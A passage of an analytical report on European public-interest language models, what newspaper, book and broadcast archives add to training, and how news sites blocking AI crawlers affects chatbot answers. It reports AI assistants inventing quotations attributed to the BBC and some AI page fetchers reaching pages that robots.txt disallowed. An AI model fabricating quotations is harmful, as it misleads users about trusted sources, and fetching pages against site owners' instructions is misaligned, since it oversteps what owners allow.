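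| Cost to users | Free, including for companies | Professional users pay for a licence |
| Suppliers' influence | They can withhold or remove text, and Kopinor meets the library regularly | A Content Board gives them a continuing say in how the project uses their work |
| Protection against copying | The licence forbids users to extract articles | Technical limits are meant to stop the model reproducing them |

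Norwegian newspapers are paid even if nobody uses Borealis, while Dutch publishers' income from GPT-NL depends on its licence revenue. Norway's annual payment is worth about 3.8 million euros. To give its suppliers as much, GPT-NL would need net licence revenue of 7.6 million euros a year, more than half of what the ministry provided to build it. If GPT-NL became very popular, its suppliers could earn far more than they would have from a fixed fee.

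The Dutch terms also give publishers a reason to want high prices for the model, while a public body that wants every school and small business to use it may want low prices. Norway avoids this conflict by charging taxpayers instead of users, so its newspapers lose nothing when the library gives a model away.

GPT-NL has the stronger claim to independence, because it isn't built on an earlier model whose training nobody in the Netherlands can inspect. By April 2026 it was being tested in a virtual assistant for local councils, in cities including Utrecht and Rotterdam.

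Bourgeus and Komorowski find that media organisations have little power in most European model projects, which tend to treat them as sources of data or future customers. They count GPT-NL among the exceptions. Another is NorLLM, a separate Norwegian family of models in which the public broadcaster NRK is a data partner. The German broadcaster WDR took part in OpenGPT-X, which produced a model covering 24 European languages. Both researchers work for a project building models with Flemish media companies, so they have a stake in such partnerships. But their examples suggest that a broadcaster can help shape a model without building one.

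### The BBC's plan for a model of its own

In 2024 the BBC considered building an in-house language model on its own. The model could have helped journalists search the archive or write in the house style without sending unpublished work to an outside company. But nobody outside the BBC could have built on it, so it would not have served the public as Borealis is meant to.

Matt Brittin, who became the BBC's director general in 2026 after many years at Google, sounds less keen on building technology in-house. He told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in July that the BBC should recover its founders' pioneering spirit, but that "building our own technology in every respect" was unlikely to be sustainable. He expected the BBC to experiment more and probably to work with partners. He was talking about technology in general and did not rule out a small model adapted to the BBC's needs.

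The BBC also has less money to spend on language models. Before Brittin arrived, it had announced plans to cut costs by 10 per cent, and licence fee payers are more likely to notice a cancelled programme than a model that was never built. The Norwegian library got new money and staff for its models, whereas the BBC would probably have to take them from other work.

A week later Brittin told the Communications and Digital Committee that Britain had no large language model of its own and that Europe had no foundation model "of scale", while trillions of dollars were going into data centres, energy and data. The French company Mistral might dispute his claim about Europe. But if he is right about the cost of competing, a broadcaster that builds its own general chatbot will be wasting its audience's money. He also described the concentration of power in a few technology companies as a threat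 to British content, which is close to the Norwegian argument for building public models.

### Does a public model have to match the largest ones?

The obvious objection to all these projects is that people will use whatever works best, and a library with about 20 AI staff cannot match OpenAI or Google. Bourgeus and Komorowski cite an estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and the European Union 4.8 per cent, most of it in private hands. A public model that is worse than a free commercial chatbot could cost a lot and attract few users.

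Sigma2 concedes that Norwegian models cannot compete in size, but says that a model refined for a well-defined field "can most certainly outperform a far larger one" in that field. The museum's search for *redsel* is a small example. The results for Borealis are weaker support, because the rivals the library discusses, Gemma and NorMistral, are also models that anyone can download. Beating Gemma at Norwegian shows that the extra training was useful, but not that Borealis writes better Norwegian than the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

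The reply also depends on the task. A homework helper, Vada's own example, needs strong general ability because it has to explain fractions, chemical reactions and the French Revolution as well as write good Nynorsk. Pupils can also easily use ChatGPT instead. A tool that turns a council's notes into a clear letter in Nynorsk needs much less general knowledge, so a smaller model may do just as well.

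Privacy is a better argument for small models. Nygård-Hansen ran a Borealis model with 4 billion parameters on an ordinary laptop and found that it worked very well. A hospital that may not send patients' records to a more capable model elsewhere could run a small one on its own machines and keep the records in the building. It would still have to test the model carefully, since the library warns against using Borealis without further checks where safety is at stake.

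A public model can also serve as insurance. If a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew a service, Norwegian schools and councils would have an alternative, and people in the country would know how to run and improve it. Borealis only has to be good enough for this purpose, but it also has to keep up. Building on Google's models has helped the library do that. It moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 in about three months, which it could hardly have done if it had trained each model from scratch. Borealis will offer less protection if the services built on it run in an American company's data centre. Bourgeus and Komorowski expect that many media services will still need commercial cloud providers for daily use, even when public supercomputers have trained the models.

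None of this does much for the many Norwegians who will keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini whatever the library releases. Letting the companies that make these chatbots train on the newspapers too might be a more effective way to give those users better Norwegian and fewer mistakes about Norway. The agreement leaves this possible, because the library's licence is not exclusive and a company with the rights holders' permission can ask the library for the files. The newspapers would have to decide whether to license their work to companies they accuse of taking it, and at what price.

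## Does archive material make models better?

The arguments about access and price all depend on the assumption that adding archive material to a model's training data improves the model. Norway's Mímir experiment tested this in 2024.

### The Mímir experiment

In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation for the use of their work in training language models. The culture ministry told the National Library to collect evidence for a payment scheme. The library and two universities had six months to do it, according to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024).

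*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the two corpora the team built. The smaller had 40.1 billion words and left out the protected books and newspapers that publishers control. The larger had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from those books and 9.1 billion from those newspapers.

The smaller corpus also contained copyrighted text. About 70 per cent of it came from two large collections of web text, much of which is surely protected. It also included some newspapers that the library could already use for language technology. So the experiment measured what publishers' archives add to a corpus made mostly of web text, which is probably what a developer wants to know.

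The larger corpus also contained nearly 15 billion extra words of other material, mostly foreign-language web pages, Wikipedia articles and program code. The team added these to keep the balance between languages. About a third of the added text was therefore not the material the team wanted to test.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each corpus, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B, a base model that the French company Mistral had trained mainly on English. All four were trained on the same amount of text, equal to about three passes over the smaller corpus or two over the larger. The team also trained copies of them on nearly 5,000 examples of following instructions.

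It then tested the models on 28 tasks and grouped the results into nine skills, such as translation, summarising and world knowledge. Each skill is worth up to 100 points, so the maximum score is 900.

| How the team trained the model | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| From scratch, then on instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | +2.9% |
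| Continued from Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | +0.6% |
| Continued from Mistral 7B, then on instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | +0.1% |

The publishers' material helped a model trained from scratch but made almost no difference to one that started from Mistral. Starting from Mistral raised the score by 16 per cent even without the publishers' books and newspapers. With no extra training, Mistral 7B scored 448, slightly more than the from-scratch model trained on all of them, although Mistral 7B was poor at Norwegian grammar and very poor at summarising.

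De la Rosa and colleagues say the small difference between the two Mistral-based models needs further testing for statistical significance. The 6.7 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it comes from one model of each kind and a second run might have given a somewhat different result.

They offer two explanations for the weak effect on Mistral. A model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more text, whatever its quality. Or Mistral's training data may already include similar text, but nobody outside the company can check because it has not published that data. If the first explanation is right, publishers' archives are worth little to a large developer. If the second is right, the archives may be valuable, but the developer already has some of that value and hasn't paid for it.

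The state paid Norwegian newspapers after the Mímir experiment, which found the smallest benefit when training started from an existing model. But the library now trains Borealis this way, starting from Google's Gemma models.

### Newspapers, books and fiction

The team also tested which kinds of text helped. It gave the from-scratch model trained on the smaller corpus further training, each time on a different part of the publishers' material and for about a sixth as long as the original training.

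| Text added | Size of collection | Change in total score | Norwegian language (38.3 before) | Variation and readability (59.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion words | +6.4% | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 billion | +3.4% | 53.0 | 60.8 |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Translated books | 4.7 billion | −1.1% | 43.6 | 62.2 |
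| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% | 41.2 | 64.3 |

Newspapers raised the total score twice as much as all the books together, even though the books contain twice as many words. With newspapers, the score for Norwegian language rose by 20 points and translation by 11, while the other seven skills together fell by about 5. World knowledge rose by less than half a point, which is surprising for a collection of news. The Norwegian language tests cover commas, grammar and idioms, so it makes sense that professionally edited text would help with them.

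Fiction had the opposite effect. The model trained on it wrote the most varied text of the nine models but came last in grammar and punctuation. The National Library of Norway calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Nobel laureate whose novels often omit full stops. Fiction still improved the Norwegian language score slightly, but the total score fell because the model became worse at reading comprehension, summarising, translation and avoiding falsehoods.

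The library did not test whether the model could tell a story. It accepts that it had no proper way to assess creative writing in Norwegian, and that its tests may therefore favour commercially useful tasks. Training also made more than five passes through the fiction but only about two through the newspapers, and that much repetition may have caused some of the decline in performance.

De la Rosa and colleagues describe fiction as the only addition that lowered the total, but translated books also lowered it in their own scores. Many of the translated books are probably novels, so the two results may have the same cause.

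The experiment also lacked a model that received the same extra training on ordinary web text, so part of the improvement from newspapers may come from training for longer. Longer training can't explain why newspapers helped and fiction hurt, though, since both models had the same amount of extra training.

The team had planned to release the models trained on the smaller corpus. When it shared the results, some rights holders asked it to reinterpret the agreements that covered their newspapers, so it removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones. A developer with 40 billion words can apparently lose one billion without much harm, which weakens the bargaining position of any single newspaper.

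### Fluency

Training on Norwegian helps a model write Norwegian. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), a technical report from a Norwegian research centre, gives Mistral 7B a score of 23.4 for knowledge of the language. NorMistral, which researchers made by training Mistral further, scores 59.2. But on questions about Norway and the world, NorMistral scores 38.7, below the original Mistral's 43.5. It seems to have lost some general knowledge while learning the language, much as the Mímir models did.

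A developer may not need an archive to get this improvement. *SAGA* (2026) describes a way to train models to write grammatical sentences in Nordic languages. With only 20,000 sentences of web text, the method raised the score for Norwegian Bokmål from 66.5 to 94.5 per cent. The smallest model compared, with 1.3 billion parameters, was originally trained on Nordic text and outscored models several times its size in all three languages. The original training language seems to have mattered more than size.

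A model can learn to write fluently even from machine-translated text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 billion tokens of either native web text or machine translations of high-quality web pages in English. An AI judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. Human judges more often preferred the native-text models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, but the models trained on translations in Bokmål. The human judges made only 482 judgements, half of them in Swedish, so their preferences are weak evidence either way.

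Archives probably matter most to a model's fluency in languages with little text on the web, such as Nynorsk and Sámi. Machine-translated text is a poor substitute when a language lacks a good translation program, as the smallest languages often do.

### Facts about a country

The Mímir team found little improvement in world knowledge. Of the two models that continued training from Mistral, the one trained on the larger corpus scored slightly lower, at 51.5 against 53.3. But the questions ranged from Norwegian quizzes to school science, and a model is unlikely to learn much about topics such as magnetism from a local newspaper.

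Tests with more local questions give a different result. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) introduced questions about Swedish public figures and sports events, many of which receive little attention abroad. Annotators took ideas for the questions from a popular radio programme. Kunz found that smaller models with more Swedish in their training did about as well as a multilingual model three times their size.

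Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) used this test in *Reading the News* to see what a newspaper archive adds. They further trained Ministral 3, a recent Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, on 14.6 million articles from Bonnier News, a private Swedish publisher where Borggren works. The model's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2 out of 100 on facts about Sweden, and from 60.1 to 71.4 on a separate set of newspaper quizzes.

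This effect is much larger than the one Mímir found for Mistral, even though both teams continued training an existing model. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference, since newspapers write a lot about celebrities and sport. An archive may teach a model a lot about one country while adding very little to its general ability.

When Borggren and colleagues trained a smaller model on news alone, its average score on newsroom tasks such as writing headlines fell from 39.7 to 37.0. The score rose to 41.5 when they mixed in some program code, English and general Swedish text. Training on a narrow subject can make a model lose other abilities, and adding broader material reduces this loss.

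The training method also mattered. The best results on facts came from LoRA, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Training all the parameters instead taught the model almost as many Swedish facts, but its score on a test of general exam knowledge dropped from 58.1 to 30.6. A library that trained its own model on newspapers could easily make it worse for most purposes.

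Retrieval can supply facts like these too, so an institution could allow it and refuse training without making the answers much worse.

### Cultural knowledge

Retrieval is less helpful for knowledge that people use without thinking, such as idioms. The Norwegian equivalent of "beat around the bush" is to walk "like the cat around the hot porridge". A model that translates the English idiom word for word will produce grammatical but unidiomatic Norwegian.

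Idahl and colleagues found that, in Norwegian, models trained on native text were better than those trained on translations at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. The native-text models led throughout training, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. On standard tests in five other languages, however, the models trained on translations scored about 15 per cent higher.

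The tests partly explain this. Many standard tests are translations from English, so they tend to reward knowledge that is common in English text. The Norwegian idioms and quizzes come from *NorEval* (2025), a collection of 24 human-created Norwegian datasets.

The native text in this experiment came from the web, so the result supports using text that Norwegians wrote but doesn't show that archives are better than websites. The web text may also include some of NRK's quizzes, which would have given the models trained on it an unfair advantage. All the models were small, with about 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn the same idioms from far fewer examples.

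Poland has a similar test, with 600 questions on subjects such as history, traditions, art and vocabulary. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that the Polish model Bielik answered 71.8 per cent correctly, more than any other open model in its comparison. This result shows that a developer who concentrates on one country can build a model that does well on such a test, but it does not measure how much any particular archive contributed.

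Public institutions can also help by supplying test questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses the NRK set of 3,600 questions and Denmark's official citizenship and residence exams. A broadcaster that refuses to let anyone train on its programmes could still write tests of how accurately chatbots answer questions about the country. It would have to keep some questions private so that developers couldn't train on the answers.

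### Speech recognition

The clearest improvement is in speech recognition. KBLab, a laboratory at the National Library of Sweden, trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper further on Swedish recordings. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had trained its largest version on 2,119 hours of Swedish. The library assembled 56,514 hours, almost 27 times as much.

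| Source | Hours in the first stage | Hours in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary debates | 21,949 | 5,119 |
| Programmes from the public broadcaster SVT, with subtitles | 18,468 | 688 |
| Other recorded television, with subtitles | 8,629 | 421 |
| YouTube, with subtitles | 7,164 | 2,001 |
| Read sentences and words (NST) | 250 | 250 |
| Dialect recordings | 54 | 54 |

The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the program transcribes "the ferry leaves at nine tomorrow" with "five" instead of "nine", one word in six is wrong, so the rate is 16.7 per cent.

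The researchers tested five model sizes on three sets of recordings. The table gives error rates for three of those sizes, with OpenAI's original first and the library's version second.

| Size of model | FLEURS | Common Voice | NST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (39 million parameters) | 59.2 → 13.2 | 67.8 → 12.9 | 85.2 → 11.2 |
| Small (244 million) | 20.6 → 7.3 | 26.4 → 6.4 | 26.4 → 6.6 |
| Large (1.55 billion) | 7.8 → 5.4 | 9.5 → 4.1 | 11.3 → 5.2 |

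Error rates for the largest model fell by 47 per cent on average. The library's small model also did better than OpenAI's large one, which has six times as many parameters. Better small models are useful to a school or small archive that wants to transcribe recordings on its own computers. OpenAI's original tiny model was almost useless in Swedish, and the library's version gets roughly seven words in eight right.

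An archive needs far more recordings than it can use in the end. The library started with more than 150,000 hours from 15 television channels and kept 8,629. The recordings ran around the clock with no information about individual programmes, and about 80 per cent of the hours with matching subtitles were duplicates. SVT supplied its material as separate programmes with reliable descriptions, and the library kept 61 per cent of it. Good records can therefore be more useful than extra hours of recordings.

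Subtitles also differ from what people say, because viewers need time to read them. *Whispering in Norwegian* (2024), which describes the Norwegian national library's earlier version of Whisper, estimates that a perfect word-for-word transcript would differ from NRK's subtitles by about 30 per cent. To address this, the Swedish team trained its model first on a wide range of speech with imperfect text, then on a smaller set with more accurate text to make its transcriptions more exact. Television made up nearly half of the first stage but only 13 per cent of the second, where parliamentary debates provided most of the hours.

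The researchers did not train a version without the broadcasts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from SVT and how much from parliament. Much of the test material is people reading sentences aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a heated studio debate. The team also used OpenAI's original model to help filter the recordings, and warns that this may have removed recordings in difficult dialects because the model couldn't understand them. The improved model could be used to recover some of them.

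These 2025 results use a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper as the baseline, so newer commercial recognisers may have closed some of the gap. Still, the improvement is large, and it came from recordings that a developer could not simply have collected from the web.

### Scanning errors and old spelling

Scanned books and newspapers contain text-recognition errors, which can make them less useful for training. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional scans of pre-1931 texts achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70 per cent.

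Better text-recognition software should recover more text from scanned pages. For *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) ran two programs on nearly 1.5 million newspaper pages from Boston Public Library. They first split each page into separate items, because columns and decorative headings confuse the software. The older program extracted 14.7 billion tokens and the newer one 16.3 billion, or 11 per cent more. They estimate that extracting this much text with a leading commercial model would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000, far more than running a small model on their own machines.

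More text is not necessarily more accurate. The newer program can correctly guess a missing word in a damaged advertisement, but it can also invent words or repeat the same one endlessly. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) warns that such programs may silently replace unusual forms with familiar ones. Levine and colleagues found that modern software sometimes inserted present-day facts into their old texts.

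Such corrections can erase old spelling, which some users want to keep. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) collected 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and trained models of up to 349 million parameters on them. When given old text to continue, these models kept period spellings such as *komisya* (now *komisja*), while modern Polish models did so only in part. Keeping the old spelling is useful for studying old newspapers, but it might be a problem in a model that writes letters for the tax office.

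Kocur also checked a sample of the scans by hand. Only 0.68 per cent of characters were wrong in the legible passages, but 45 per cent of the passages were too damaged to correct. An institution that quotes an error rate should therefore say which passages it left out.

The corpus has no newspapers from Polona, the Polish national library's digital collection, which Kocur considers the best source for the period. Polona's text service required a login when Kocur collected the data in summer 2026, though it no longer did by November. Kocur built the corpus mainly from the Internet Archive, so the library's restriction made the Polish corpus worse but didn't prevent Kocur from building it.

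A model can learn a language from old text, but it cannot learn about the modern world. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on Harvard's books. It answered 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. But Qwen3-4B was also trained on far more text, so the age of the books cannot explain the whole difference.

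Levine and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a second model on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing as their historical model. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but the historical model was weaker on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. So a library can help a small language by releasing its old books, but a developer will still need recent text to build a useful assistant.

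### National models and commercial ones

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which already write Norwegian, Swedish and Polish well. A 6.7 per cent gain for a small model trained from scratch is weak evidence of how much the same newspapers would improve one of those larger models. The effect would probably be smaller, since it almost disappeared when the Mímir team started from Mistral, a model that was already trained.

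Direct comparisons with the best commercial models are rare. The NorwAI report includes OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old and did not beat a small Norwegian model at conversation. The comparisons for Bielik cover open models. Borggren and colleagues also test only models of similar size that anyone can download, but their results are useful because they include earlier models intended for Scandinavian languages.

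| Model | Training | Average on seven Swedish tests | Facts about Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 6.7B | From scratch on Scandinavian languages | 21.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama SW3 8B | Meta's Llama, continued on Scandinavian languages | 36.0 | 23.5 |
| Apertus 8B | From scratch on many languages | 48.7 | 18.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral's general model | 58.7 | 20.6 |
| BonLM 8B (LoRA) | Ministral 3, continued on Swedish news | 57.4 | 42.2 |

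Ministral, Mistral's newer general model, easily beat both Scandinavian models on the seven tests, which suggests that a national model can fall behind within a few years. On facts about Sweden, however, Llama SW3 scored slightly higher than Ministral. BonLM, the newspaper model, kept most of Ministral's general ability and scored far higher than it on facts about Sweden. Continuing to train a recent general model therefore looks better than starting from scratch, at least for an institution that cares more about results than independence.

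A specialised model has a better chance when the language is very small and the task is narrow. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes a system for translating between Polish and Silesian, a regional language of southern Poland, that outperformed both open and commercial models. The researchers tested the rival models with simple instructions and near-default settings, so a determined user might get better translations from them, but most people who need a translation will not spend long adjusting the instructions.

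An institution that wants to know what its archive is worth could start by giving the leading chatbots the existing tests of idioms, national facts and dialect speech, running the factual questions with web search off and then on. If a chatbot fails only with search off, letting it retrieve archive material may be enough. The case for training on the archive is stronger if it fails both times.

Only AI companies can run the decisive experiment of adding an archive to a leading model's training data and measuring the difference. A public broadcaster could make this experiment a condition of licensing its archive and require the developer to publish the results.

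For now, developers seem able to manage without the websites that refuse them. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examines what a model loses when its developer obeys robots.txt, and concludes that developers can still train a good model on the remaining pages. The researchers tested only models small enough for a university's budget, and they warn that the loss may grow as more owners opt out.

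## What the public loses when trusted sources are withheld

People who ask chatbots about the news may get worse answers when websites refuse AI developers, even if the developers can train good models without those sites. The BBC blocks AI companies to protect its rights and its reputation for accuracy. *Levelling the playing field*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), calls that policy "largely self-defeating". IPPR is a British think tank that wants AI companies to pay for the news they use.

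IPPR objects that some AI tools cite the BBC despite its block, while others comply and their users get BBC stories second-hand or not at all. The first problem needs better enforcement, but where the block works, the public goes without the BBC's reporting until the BBC and the AI company agree terms.

For now, this affects a minority of people. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports on a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which the BBC still dominates. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) cites the Reuters Institute's international survey, in which 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news. In 2025, the figure was 7 per cent overall and 15 per cent among people under 25. Most people who don't find the BBC in ChatGPT can still turn on the radio, so the loss falls mainly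 on those who no longer think to.

### Which outlets the chatbots cite

In a "small-scale experiment", IPPR put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI tools, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. It reported the results on 30 January in *Revealed* (2026). One of the tools, Google's AI Overviews, shows summaries above ordinary search results, but it produced them for only 61 of the queries.

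That month the BBC was blocking all eleven AI crawlers that BuzzStream, a public relations platform provider, had checked. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) lists the crawlers.

| Tool | Answers that cited the BBC | The BBC's position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | Blocked OpenAI's crawlers |
| Gemini | None | Blocked Google-Extended, which covers Gemini |
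| Perplexity | 36% | Blocked Perplexity's crawlers |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | Could not block them without blocking Google's search crawler |

The most useful comparison is between Google's two tools, Gemini and AI Overviews. Sites can list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their content out of Gemini, but this has no effect on AI Overviews. The BBC was missing from Gemini and appeared in half of the Overviews. The block does seem to work when a company honours it, though it may not explain the whole gap, because the tools may also choose sources differently.

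Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cites the BBC widely despite the block. These citations are harder to interpret, because a link alone doesn't show whether Perplexity visited the page or found it through someone else's search index.

ChatGPT cited The Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers, followed by Reuters, The Independent and the Financial Times. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which probably helps. But a broadcaster that opened its site to OpenAI could not count on ChatGPT using it. The Independent and GB News both allowed all the crawlers that BuzzStream checked, yet GB News appeared in only 3 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph, which blocked them all, appeared in 4 per cent.

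IPPR counted links and did not check whether the answers were right. Someone who asks about interest rates and gets an answer based on Reuters and the Financial Times has lost little. The loss is greater when only the BBC covered a story, as may happen with a council meeting or one of its own investigations.

IPPR also worries that AI tools draw on too few outlets. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34 per cent of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand. Adding the BBC would not necessarily fix this, since a tool could depend on the BBC instead of The Guardian. But it would give users a source with a legal duty of impartiality, which no newspaper has.

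In its second analysis, IPPR asked ChatGPT about the BBC's reporting on popular news topics, and ChatGPT answered from secondary sources. IPPR argues that this raises the risk of misrepresentation, which is plausible. Suppose the BBC reports that a care company falsified its records and includes the company's denial. If a newspaper summarises the story without the denial and ChatGPT relies on that summary, its users won't see the denial. If the BBC later corrects its report, they may never see the correction either. However, IPPR gives no figures for how often ChatGPT's second-hand answers were wrong.

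### Would access cure the faults?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer news questions when they have access to trusted sources. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters then marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

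They found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 per cent, which included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Twenty per cent of answers had significant problems with accuracy, and 14 per cent lacked important context. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant faults in 76 per cent of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent.

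Many of these broadcasters normally block AI companies, but they lifted their blocks for the test. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The BBC had opened its website for its first study too (Owen, 2025). So the assistants made these mistakes while they had permission to read the broadcasters' sites.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with access. Asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity altered a union leader's words from a BBC article and added two quotations that seem to be invented. Of the answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15 per cent misrepresented its content with significant inaccuracies. In these cases, the assistants had access to the content but still attributed errors to a trusted source.

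Other mistakes came from old material. Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. This is a particular risk for institutions with long archives, because opening them for retrieval gives an assistant more old pages that it could present as current news. An archive could reduce the risk by dating its files clearly, but the assistant still has to use the dates.

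Assistants also overlooked good sources or chose bad ones. ChatGPT falsely stated that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information about the World Cup. In answers to Czech Radio, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers, 58 per cent were Wikipedia pages. Its parent company is suing OpenAI, and the lawsuit may have made ChatGPT avoid Radio-Canada's journalism even with the block lifted.

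The study therefore shows that access is not enough, but not how much it helps. To measure that, the broadcasters would have needed to ask the same questions with their blocks in place. They could have done this just before they removed the blocks for the test, or after they restored them. In a future round, they could ask every question twice, a few days apart, once with the blocks and once without, and compare the answers.

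The results are also getting old. The EBU and the BBC tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default model by the time they published. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant faults fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months, although the two rounds used different questions. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures.

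A newer test of a different skill, spotting foreign propaganda, gave better results. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they put 30 such questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

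Rejecting a false story is easier than quoting a broadcaster accurately, so this test doesn't replace the EBU's. But it is a good reason not to assume that 45 per cent of today's answers have serious faults. If assistants keep getting better at handling their sources, lack of access will account for a larger share of the remaining faults, and IPPR's case against blocking will strengthen.

A broadcaster that allows access risks its reputation. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Blocking access protects the broadcaster from some of that damage but leaves people who use chatbots for news worse off.

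### How many sites block AI crawlers

Blocking AI crawlers has become normal for large news sites, but the figures depend on which crawlers are counted. At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute at Oxford University examined the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. It found that 48 per cent of broadcasters blocked OpenAI, compared with 57 per cent of newspapers and magazines.

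Later figures come from companies with commercial interests. BuzzStream sells to customers who want media coverage. FT Strategies, a consultancy, advises publishers on protecting and selling their content. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, a network company that sells tools for blocking bots. None of them has an obvious reason to misreport what a public robots.txt file contains, but they choose which sites to count.

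| Date | Measured by | Sites | Share or number that blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Reuters Institute | Top news sites in ten countries | OpenAI 48%; Google's AI crawler 24% |
| January 2026 | BuzzStream | Almost 100 of the biggest UK and US news sites | At least one training crawler 79%; at least one retrieval crawler 71% |
| July 2026 | FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | GPTBot 39; Google-Extended 33; OAI-SearchBot 16 |
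| November 2026 | Cloudflare | 4,468 sites of all kinds | GPTBot 21.5% |

The January and July figures for retrieval seem to conflict because BuzzStream counted a site if it blocked any one of four retrieval crawlers, while FT Strategies counted complete blocks on each crawler separately. Of the 70 publishers in the FT Strategies figures, 23 blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but gave its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, at least some access. They apparently want ChatGPT to find and link to their stories without OpenAI training on them.

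The BBC is stricter than most. By blocking retrieval too, it gives up links and readers that many of its competitors still want.

### How many crawlers obey

Some blocks may fail because of mistakes in the site's robots.txt file. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said in January that his organisation had found "a lot of typos" in publishers' files.

The main figures on how often AI bots obey robots.txt come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, so it benefits when publishers lose faith in robots.txt. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024.

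AI page fetchers load a page when a user asks a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of those in Europe reached pages that sites had disallowed, according to TollBit figures reported in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The 2025 figure is a share of requests rather than fetchers, so the two figures don't show a trend.

ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. TollBit counts every such visit as a breach, but OpenAI and Perplexity say that robots.txt may not cover visits of this kind. Anthropic says that all its bots respect the file.

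OpenAI's policy gives some support to the claim that blocking is self-defeating. A site that blocks both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User loses most of its visibility in ChatGPT and still can't be sure of keeping its text out.

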